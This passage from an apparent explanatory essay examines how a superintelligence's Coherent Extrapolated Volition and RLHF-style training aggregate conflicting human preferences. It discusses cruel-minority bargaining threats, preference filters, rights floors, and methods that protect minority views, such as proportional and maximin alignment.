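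His remaining safeguard was a human who could stop the process. He wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers could not adjust a running CEV to suit themselves, but they could refuse to continue at any point before the final decision, or leave that choice to the Last Judge. If either refused, the programmers might instead extrapolate from an idealised generic human with an initial push towards altruism, or from an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people.

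A judge can also mistake moral progress for cruelty. Yudkowsky imagined Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. Most abolitionists would have been glad that slavery had ended, but would have recoiled from interracial marriage and perhaps wondered whether abolition had been a good idea. A tolerant judge from 1800 might have switched off a future that was much better for a persecuted minority. A similar example on Arbital describes ancient Greeks horrified by a future without glorious deaths in battle.

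### A veto for the people who build the AI

Arbital takes up the same problem with a larger majority. Suppose 90 per cent of people, after any reasonable extrapolation, would allow the ownership of artificial people as slaves, provided that they themselves were among the owners. They would enjoy their power so much that even a minority with very strong objections could not outweigh them. Being fair to the 90 per cent would then mean being unfair to the artificial people. Arbital's answer is a procedure with three stages:

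1. The AI works out what all living humans would want together, giving everyone equal weight.
2. The project's contributors then get their separate weighted yes-or-no vote, based on their own extrapolated wishes. If they accept the result, the AI carries it out.
3. If they reject it, the AI starts again with all living humans. This time it leaves out any part of a person's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes or welfare if it held power. The contributors vote on this fallback too, and if they reject it, the AI shuts down safely.

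The AI also removes some strategic thinking. In the first stage, it extrapolates people as if they weren't worried about the coming check. In the second, contributors can reject a result only if they judge it too horrible to allow, not just because they would prefer the fallback.

Arbital defends the fallback as poetic justice, since someone who thinks it acceptable to act without regard for others cannot fairly complain when others do the same to them. This is a strong reply to a would-be slave owner, but a weaker one to people whose disregard for others is harder to judge. For example, a persecuted group might take revenge if it suddenly had unchecked power, and a strict religious community might impose its rules on everyone out of sincere concern for their souls. The AI would have to decide whether such people cared about others in the right way, and both groups could lose influence that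 they would never have misused in practice.

The procedure gives contributors a privilege. If the first stage selected A in the 100-person example, the thirty could not reject it unless they had helped to build the AI. Someone who had paid for most of the project might hold most of the weight in the vote. The vote protects victims only if the contributors are kinder than everyone else. Cruel contributors could reject a kind plan, although they could not replace it with their own.

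Arbital's defence is that people should not have to run something they would regret having built. That is a good reason to let them stop, but not to let them retry without limit, because a group that can keep rejecting results and redesigning the procedure can eventually choose the result. Yudkowsky's limit of about three tries would help. He put the influence this gives programmers at 1.6 bits, the information needed to pick one of three options.

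### Cruel minorities

In the moral parliament, which Arbital borrowed for CEV, delegates bargain as if a random draw would settle any disagreement. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg argued that this gives enormous power to anyone who wants to hurt everyone else.

In Cederborg's example, a tiny number of fanatics think everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates sincerely intend to vote for the maximum punishment unless the others offer them something they prefer to a small chance of it. The heretics' delegates fear even that small chance, so they agree to vote for a lesser punishment. The lesser punishment can still be appalling, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In the example, the lesser punishment is that the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic to care about, and then tortures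 them all.

Suppose 99 people want a future worth 1 to each of them, and the hundredth is a fanatic who wants one worth −100 to each of the others. Random dictatorship is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

to each of the 99. They would rather let the fanatic keep every resource in the universe and get 0 themselves, as long as he left them alone. Almost any demand that stopped short of harming them would be better than the draw.

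Yudkowsky conceded the point in a note he added to Arbital's page in 2023. He wrote that if 1 per cent of people truly wanted to create hell for everyone else, and hell was 100 times as bad as heaven was good, they could "steal the entire future". He thought this was more than enough reason not to start bargaining from random dictatorship. He also said that anyone who might miss the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

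The fanatic could demand at most the entire future, but what he would get depends on the bargaining rule. Suppose there is also a lesser punishment, worth −5 to each of the 99. The fanatic values the good future at 0, the lesser punishment at 0.5 and the maximum punishment at 1. The table shows the outcome if the group maximises the Nash product, with one factor per person and random dictatorship as the disagreement point.

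| Maximum punishment, value to each of the 99 | Random draw, value to each of the 99 | Chance of the lesser punishment under the deal | Deal, value to each of the 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −0.01 | 2% | 0.87 |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 4% | 0.78 |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | 19% | −0.12 |
| −100,000 | −999.01 | 100% | −5 |

At −100 the fanatic gets very little, so under this rule he would not control the future with Yudkowsky's numbers. But his own utilities are the same in every row, so his influence grows only because what he wants becomes worse for everyone else. A very powerful AI could make it worse almost without limit.

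Averaging can also let a cruel person decide the outcome if the group first gives everyone's utilities the same variance. In Cederborg's later essay, Bob wants one exact outcome and considers all the others equally worthless. With a million options, Bob's utilities have a standard deviation of about 0.001, so after normalisation his favourite is worth about 1,000 more to him than anything else. For someone who likes half of the options and dislikes the rest, the gap between good and bad is only 2. Bob could therefore outvote almost 500 such people, even if they all thought his choice was the worst possible. His advantage grows with the square root of the number of options, and with about 3 × 10^20 options he would outvote eight billion people. Range normalisation would prevent this, since it makes the largest gap 1 for everyone.

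Cederborg suggests that people overlooked such problems because they borrowed these methods from work on moral uncertainty. A person weighing several moral theories is unlikely to take seriously one that demands suffering for the other theories, but among billions of people, some are certain to want others to suffer.

### Influence over preferences about oneself

Cederborg's remedy is to filter preferences before the bargaining starts. The AI would count a preference about any person, say Steve, only if it expressed concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The AI would then ignore the fanatics' wish to punish heretics, so the heretics would not have to make concessions to avoid punishment.

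He argues in the later essay that no AI could both follow such a rule and do what a group wants. His example is Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to remain someone who does. Everyone else wants him just as strongly to stop being that kind of person. The AI could change him without side effects, and nobody has any view about personal freedom. An AI that did what the group wanted would change Dave, but one that gave him real influence over preferences about himself would leave him alone.

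Cederborg concludes that nobody should build an AI that simply does what a group wants. The example equally supports the more modest conclusion that the group should decide most things but not what kind of person Dave is.

Under this remedy, Steve decides which unwelcome preferences count, but somebody else has to decide which preferences express concern for him. A fanatic might sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul, and Dave's neighbours might be worried about his joints. If concern includes whatever people believe is good for Steve, the remedy again allows persecution, but if it includes only what Steve would recognise as good for him, it might exclude a parent's wish for a baby to grow up.

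The remedy could also exclude just complaints. A minority living under a cruel local ruler might want the AI to remove him, but he would not approve of counting that wish. The remedy also doesn't help anyone the AI doesn't consult. The artificial slaves in Arbital's example don't exist yet, so the 90 per cent would not need anyone's approval for their plans.

### Leaving out preferences about other people

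A broader filter would ignore everyone's wishes about other people's lives. In the 1970s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called these external preferences, to distinguish them from personal preferences about what one has or does oneself. He objected that counting them is a form of double counting, because what you get then depends on how others feel about you as well as on what each person wants for themselves.

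This filter would let the thirty live separately in the earlier example where the seventy wanted everyone to live under A. If the AI ignored that preference, each of the seventy would get 1 from living under A, whatever the thirty did. Separation would then total 100, so averaging would allow it.

But many external preferences are kind. A vegetarian's wish to protect animals is external, and so is the wish to free a slave. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the 20 per cent object to torture only for the sake of the victims. A filter that ignored external preferences would disregard the objections of the only people trying to stop the torture, and would leave the other 80 per cent free to do what they liked with their computers.

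Although Harsanyi defended averaging, he proposed a narrower filter that would exclude antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. This would keep the vegetarian's wish and exclude the sadist's, but somebody would have to judge people's motives. People who have suffered persecution may want their persecutors to face trial out of both resentment and a sense of justice, and an AI that noticed only the resentment would dismiss a legitimate demand.

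A very capable AI might distinguish malice from other reasons for harming someone, as it could with Fred, who hated Steve and made up a reason for killing him. It would have more trouble with Cederborg's fanatics, who sincerely believe that heretics deserve to suffer, because a search for malice might find only a mistaken moral belief. The search might also find no malice in the selfish 80 per cent, some of whom would be indifferent to the victims.

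### A floor of rights

Rights can limit a group's options without anyone judging people's motives. The AI would first remove every option that violated a right, then apply its usual rule to the rest. A right not to suffer torture would protect the 49 per cent from the 51 per cent, and the 99 from the fanatic. Even a floor that permitted some harm would weaken the fanatic's threat. If no option could be worse than −10 for anyone, random dictatorship would be worth 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 to each of the 99, so they would have little reason to make concessions.

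A commenter on Cederborg's 2023 post proposed two rules of this kind. The first would let anyone have all knowledge of their existence deleted from other people's minds. Under the second, nobody could be in an outcome without consenting to it, and suicide would always be an option. Cederborg agreed that these rules would prevent some bad outcomes, but not the one in his example, because the fanatics in it want all heretics to suffer. He was right about the first rule, since a fanatic can want to punish heretics he has never heard of. The second would at least limit how long the AI could torture someone, but it would do little to protect a person who wants to live.

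Whoever writes a floor of rights decides what counts as harm. A list written in the United States in 1800 might have protected slaveholders' property and given the people they enslaved no say. Yudkowsky's fear of listing the wrong rights is a better argument against a long list than a short one, because a ban on torture is less likely to be a mistake than a detailed right to property. Even with a short list, someone would have to decide whether its rights extend to artificial people and animals.

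A floor also only protects people from falling below it. Option A might not violate anyone's rights, so averaging could still give the thirty nothing. They would also need a proportional rule.

### A harmless disagreement point

Designers could also leave people's preferences alone and make sure that nobody can gain by threatening harm. The AI researcher known as davidad has suggested interpreting the random draw differently, so that the winner chooses only among Pareto improvements, meaning outcomes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off than in a world without superintelligence. A fanatic who won the draw could not choose to punish heretics, because that would leave them worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

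Cederborg objects that in a group of billions, whatever the AI did would make things worse for someone, even if it did nothing. For example, a fanatic might think that an AI that lets heretics escape punishment is worse than no AI at all. He could then block any outcome that helped the heretics, because it would be worse for him.

Such people might be rare. Many fanatics already trade with people they consider wicked, so they might accept a good future for heretics in return for a better one for themselves. Extrapolation might change others' minds. But the rule requires that nobody be worse off, so one person who refused every offer would make it impossible to satisfy. The AI could ignore objections that rest only on a wish for others to suffer, but then it would need Harsanyi's filter after all.

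The Nash product is less fragile, because it can measure gains from a harmless disagreement point without giving anyone a complete veto. Suppose having no AI is worth 0 to all hundred people in the fanatic example. The good future is also worth 0 to the fanatic, and maximizing the Nash product never leaves anyone with no gain if some lottery would give everyone a gain. The lesser punishment therefore gets a chance of 1 in 600. That is far less than the fanatic got when bargaining started from random dictatorship, and it stays the same however terrible the maximum punishment is. To remove this chance completely, the rule would have to consider each possible result of the lottery separately and reject any that left someone worse off than having no AI.

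Choosing a harmless disagreement point means deciding what the world would be like without the AI, and whether to include the harm people already suffer. If that harm is included, the rule could ignore an enslaved minority's wish to be freed, because freeing them would leave slaveholders worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

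## Minority views in language models trained on pooled feedback

Companies that train language models already combine many people's preferences by machine, probably on a larger scale than anyone else. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and nobody extrapolates what the annotator would pick after more study or reflection. The data therefore mix lasting disagreements with mistakes that extrapolation might remove. But developers still have to turn conflicting judgments into one model, and researchers can measure how this affects minority views.

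### How many judgments become one score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a single score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

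chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)).

The formula treats annotators as interchangeable. Suppose seventy annotators always prefer A and thirty always prefer B. The pooled data look the same as if each of the hundred picked A 70 per cent of the time. Either way, the best-fitting gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

In 2023 Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that this procedure ranks answers as a Borda count would. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the mathematics back to a 1929 paper on tournaments. Their proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score:

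1. If an answer wins more comparisons than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit. Training therefore continues until each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins.
2. Against the same rivals, a higher score always means more predicted wins. The answer with the highest score is therefore the one that wins the largest fraction of its comparisons.
3. An answer's Borda points are the number of comparisons it wins, so the Borda count produces the same order.

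In the 100-person example, a pooled reward would therefore favour A, as the Borda count did, until somebody added a slightly worse copy of C. This sensitivity to near-copies matters more for language models than for elections, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

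Real reward models can't score each answer independently, because they have to judge new answers from features they share with old ones. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a simple reward model of this kind, trained on pooled feedback, can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

Developers often simplify the data further by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which makes a 51 to 49 split look unanimous. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) gives a reason to accept this by showing that, on yes-or-no questions, a majority vote among a large enough sample of annotators comes close to maximising the average share of people who agree with each decision. But that average can be high even if the same people disagree with every decision.

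### How training turns 70 per cent into nearly all

The second stage of RLHF can greatly increase the majority's advantage. In theory, the best-trained model multiplies its original odds of giving A instead of B by e^(strength × gap), where strength is how hard developers push for high scores and gap is the difference between the two answers' scores. If the model originally gave both answers equally often, the odds become (70/30)^strength.

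| Strength of optimisation | How often the model gives A, if 70% prefer it | How often the model gives A, if 51% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 51% |
| 2 | 84% | 52% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 55% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 60% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 98% |

At a strength of 1, the model behaves like random dictatorship. At a strength of 5, the thirty get their preferred answer about one time in seventy, even though the reward model recorded the size of the disagreement correctly.

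A minority's preferences can go unmet even when they are compatible with the majority's. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used film reviews to create a majority that wanted positive text regardless of length and a minority that wanted concise text regardless of sentiment. A short, positive review would have satisfied both groups, but the model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive sentences and ignored conciseness. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that the gap between the pooled reward and a group's own reward has a minimum size, which increases as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more unusual.

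Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does not use the single score. It aims for a model whose answers people prefer to any other model's at least half the time. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash product. NLHF produces a maximal lottery, so it still gives a persistent minority nothing.

### Inferring each group's share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that gives minorities a share of the model's answers without knowing who belongs to them. It defines a group as everyone with the same favourite answer. Its main axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires the frequency of each group's favourite to be at least some fraction of the group's share of the population. If 30 per cent of people favour B and the fraction is one half, B must appear at least 15 per cent of the time. Random dictatorship achieves a fraction of 1, while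 RLHF and NLHF can't guarantee any fraction above 0.

The angular mean needs each person's scoring vector, but Kim and colleagues use only pooled comparisons. These set an upper limit on the size of each group that shares a favourite answer, but don't show its actual size. Everyone whose favourite is A will choose A over any rival, so A's group can't be larger than A's lowest vote share against any rival. The method finds this limit for each answer, then gives each answer a probability proportional to its limit.

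With only two answers and a 70 to 30 split, the limits are 70 and 30 per cent, so the method gives exact shares. In the 100-person example, the limits are 70 for A, 30 for B, 30 for C and 0 for D. Dividing each by their total of 130 gives A a 54 per cent chance, and B and C 23 per cent each. C gets a chance, although it is nobody's favourite, because the same comparisons could have come from a population in which thirty people liked it best. This uncertainty happens to help the minority here, since type 2 people expect 0.37 and type 1 people 0.68, compared with 0.30 and 0.70 under random dictatorship.

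No method can recover the exact shares from pooled comparisons. Kim and colleagues give two populations that produce identical data:

| Population | Rankings | Exact shares for x, y and z |
|---|---|---|
| First | A third each rank x-y-z, y-x-z and z-x-y | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Second | Two thirds rank x-y-z and one third z-y-x | 67%, 0, 33% |

In both populations, two thirds prefer x to y, x to z and y to z, so the method gives the same result for both, with x at 50 per cent and y and z at 25 per cent each. Every group in either population gets at least three quarters of its exact share. Developers can calculate this guaranteed fraction from the data by dividing 1 by the sum of the limits. The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. With twenty answers, no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee every group more than a tenth of its share.

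### Limiting what a group can gain by lying

A second axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits how far a group can promote its favourite by misreporting its other preferences. Suppose 30 per cent of people rank x-y-z, 45 per cent rank y-x-z and 25 per cent rank z-x-y. The Borda count picks x. If the 45 per cent falsely rank x last, the count picks y instead, so y's chance rises from 0 to 100 per cent. Under the proportional method, the same lie raises y's chance from 36 to 45 per cent.

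Kim and colleagues prove that a group can't raise its favourite's chance above the midpoint between its share and 100 per cent. For a group of 30 per cent, the limit is 65 per cent.

The axiom counts only first choices, so it can miss harm to a minority that would value a compromise. In the 100-person example, if the seventy claimed to prefer B to C, C's limit would fall to zero, leaving A with 70 per cent and B with 30 per cent. Each type 1 person would gain only about 0.02, but each type 2 person would lose about 0.07.

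### What proportional shares cost

A proportional rule can't always choose the answer that beats every other in a majority vote, because when there are only two answers, doing so would leave the smaller group with nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually shifts the method from proportional shares towards majority rule.

They first tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The win rate is how often people prefer the recommended film to one chosen at random.

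| Method | Win rate | Fraction of its share that the worst-served group gets |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional setting | 59.9% | 49% |
| Most majoritarian setting | 77.8% | 0 |
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |

Proportional shares lowered the win rate by 18 percentage points. This loss is substantial, although win rate favours popular films over those that a few people love. The worst-served group did better than the guarantee, which was about 26 per cent on these data. Groups also gained less by misreporting their preferences. Doing so raised the chance of a group's favourite by 6.1 points on average under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF, but by less than 0.1 under the new method at one intermediate setting.

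The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three tests. In the first, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours. The other two each had groups of 80 and 20 per cent, which differed in expertise (schoolchildren and PhD students) in one test and in whether they wanted a friendly style in the other. The researchers compared the results with those of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pooled comparisons without a separate reward model. Win rates here are against the original model.

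| Test | Proportional: win rate | Proportional: worst-served group | DPO: win rate | DPO: worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% | 8.8% | 85.7% | 0.0% |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 14.3% | 77.0% | 13.2% |
| Style | 84.0% | 50.1% | 84.8% | 37.9% |

The colour test showed the expected trade-off, with a loss of 24 points in win rate. In the other two tests the win rate fell by less than one point, but the expertise test also showed almost no benefit. In theory, each of two groups should get its full share, but the worse-served group in the expertise test got only a seventh of that. If it was the 20 per cent minority, only about 3 per cent of the answers suited it. Kim and colleagues attribute this to noise from GPT-4.1, which they used to judge which group each answer suited. GPT-4.1 also generated the comparisons in these two tests, so the tests are better evidence that the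 method can run on a language model than that it would protect real people.

Proportional shares also preserve mistakes. If 5 per cent of annotators wrongly pick Lyon over Paris as the capital of France, the model will answer "Lyon" 5 per cent of the time. Pooling works better for such questions, for the reason Condorcet gave. Extrapolated preferences would make proportional shares easier to defend, because better-informed people would all choose Paris and only real disagreements would remain.

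### Putting the worst-off group first

Chakraborty and colleagues use several reward models instead of one. Their algorithm estimates which group each annotator belongs to, fits a reward model to each group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model to maximize the average reward of the worst-off group, following the maximin principle. The researchers report that this outperformed existing methods on the language models GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B.

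This approach suits the film reviews, because a model could satisfy both groups with little loss to either. It is harder to defend when groups want opposite things. Maximin ignores group sizes, so a small cluster of careless or malicious annotators could count as much as everyone else. The method also has to compare reward levels between groups, although the Bradley–Terry formula determines only the gaps between scores within each group.

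Later work pursues this goal differently. *MPO* (2025) points to practical limitations in MaxMin-RLHF and instead mixes models already trained for different preferences. It treats maximin as a weighted average of the groups' rewards, using the weights that make the average lowest. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) changes the training signal by scoring each answer relative to the rewards of the group it is meant for, so the majority's rewards don't set the standard for a minority's answers.

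### Keeping several reward models

Separate reward models can help even without maximin. In a controlled experiment, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found that learning each group's reward separately reduced the gaps between groups and made the model more accurate across them. Developers must then decide how to use the different rewards. Halpern and colleagues describe options such as showing the user more than one answer, drafting a statement that different groups could accept, choosing a model at random, or using the model that matches the user's views.

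Choosing between the majority's and the minority's answers at random is random dictatorship again. Over millions of conversations, about 30 per cent of answers would reflect the minority's view, but a user who holds that view would still dislike the other 70 per cent. Matching the model to each user could give everyone what they want, much as letting groups live apart did.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a matching method for groups that overlap, as when one user is young, religious and a nurse. The method trains a single model whose answers depend on all the groups a user belongs to. Within each group, no fixed mix of answers should be much more popular than the model's answers.

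One test of the new method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The measure was distortion, which is the average satisfaction a group would get from its best fixed mix of coffees divided by what it actually gets. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 under NLHF and 1.08 under the new method, so that group got roughly 78 and 93 per cent, respectively, of the satisfaction available from its best fixed mix. Every group did better under the new method than under NLHF. The minority could gain without the majority losing because people didn't all have to drink the same coffee.

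*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for going further and fitting the model to each person. It points out that losses add up when someone is in the minority on several matters at once, such as formality, detail and tone. If 70 per cent of people hold the majority view on each of these three matters, and their views on the three are independent, a model that always follows the majority suits only 34 per cent of people on all three (0.7³). Another 3 per cent are not suited on any of them. Personalisation would avoid this, but Halpern and colleagues warn that it could reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they get.

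### How much depends on knowing the groups

When seventy people prefer A and thirty prefer B, the methods give very different results, partly because they use different information about the groups.

| Method | What developers need to know about groups | How often A appears |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with strong optimisation | Nothing | Nearly always |
| NLHF | Nothing | Always |
| Proportional method | Nothing, since comparisons limit the possible group sizes | 70% |
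| Maximin | Groups inferred from the data | 50% |
| Separate answers for each group | Each user's groups, in training and in use | Always for the seventy, never for the thirty |

Separate answers give the best result in this table, but they don't help with a choice that everyone has to share. They also depend on useful group labels. People of the same age or religion often disagree, and dividing them into finer groups leaves fewer people to learn each group's views from.

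Without any labels, serious errors can go unnoticed. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, where 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other prefer A. A model that reversed these figures would badly misrepresent both groups but still match the overall 50 to 50 split. The paper also reviews 70 works on representing disagreement in language models, of which only 29 specify both what the model should do with disagreement and which real population it should represent.

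*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the contractors who label data may not represent society. If a group makes up 30 per cent of the public but only 10 per cent of annotators, even a perfectly proportional method would give its views only 10 per cent of the weight. The survey adds that some work linking these training methods to social choice theory is still in preprint.

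The existing tests also do not fully show what the majority gives up, because the losses of 18 and 24 points in the proportional tests are averages over everyone, including the minorities the method was meant to help.

One comparison per person also can't show how much anyone cares. An even split between A and B could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two halves of the population strongly disagree. Applying a rule such as the Nash product requires distinguishing these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one can reveal which kinds of people make up the population and how common each kind is. Developers could then use almost any of these rules without asking anyone which group they belong to.
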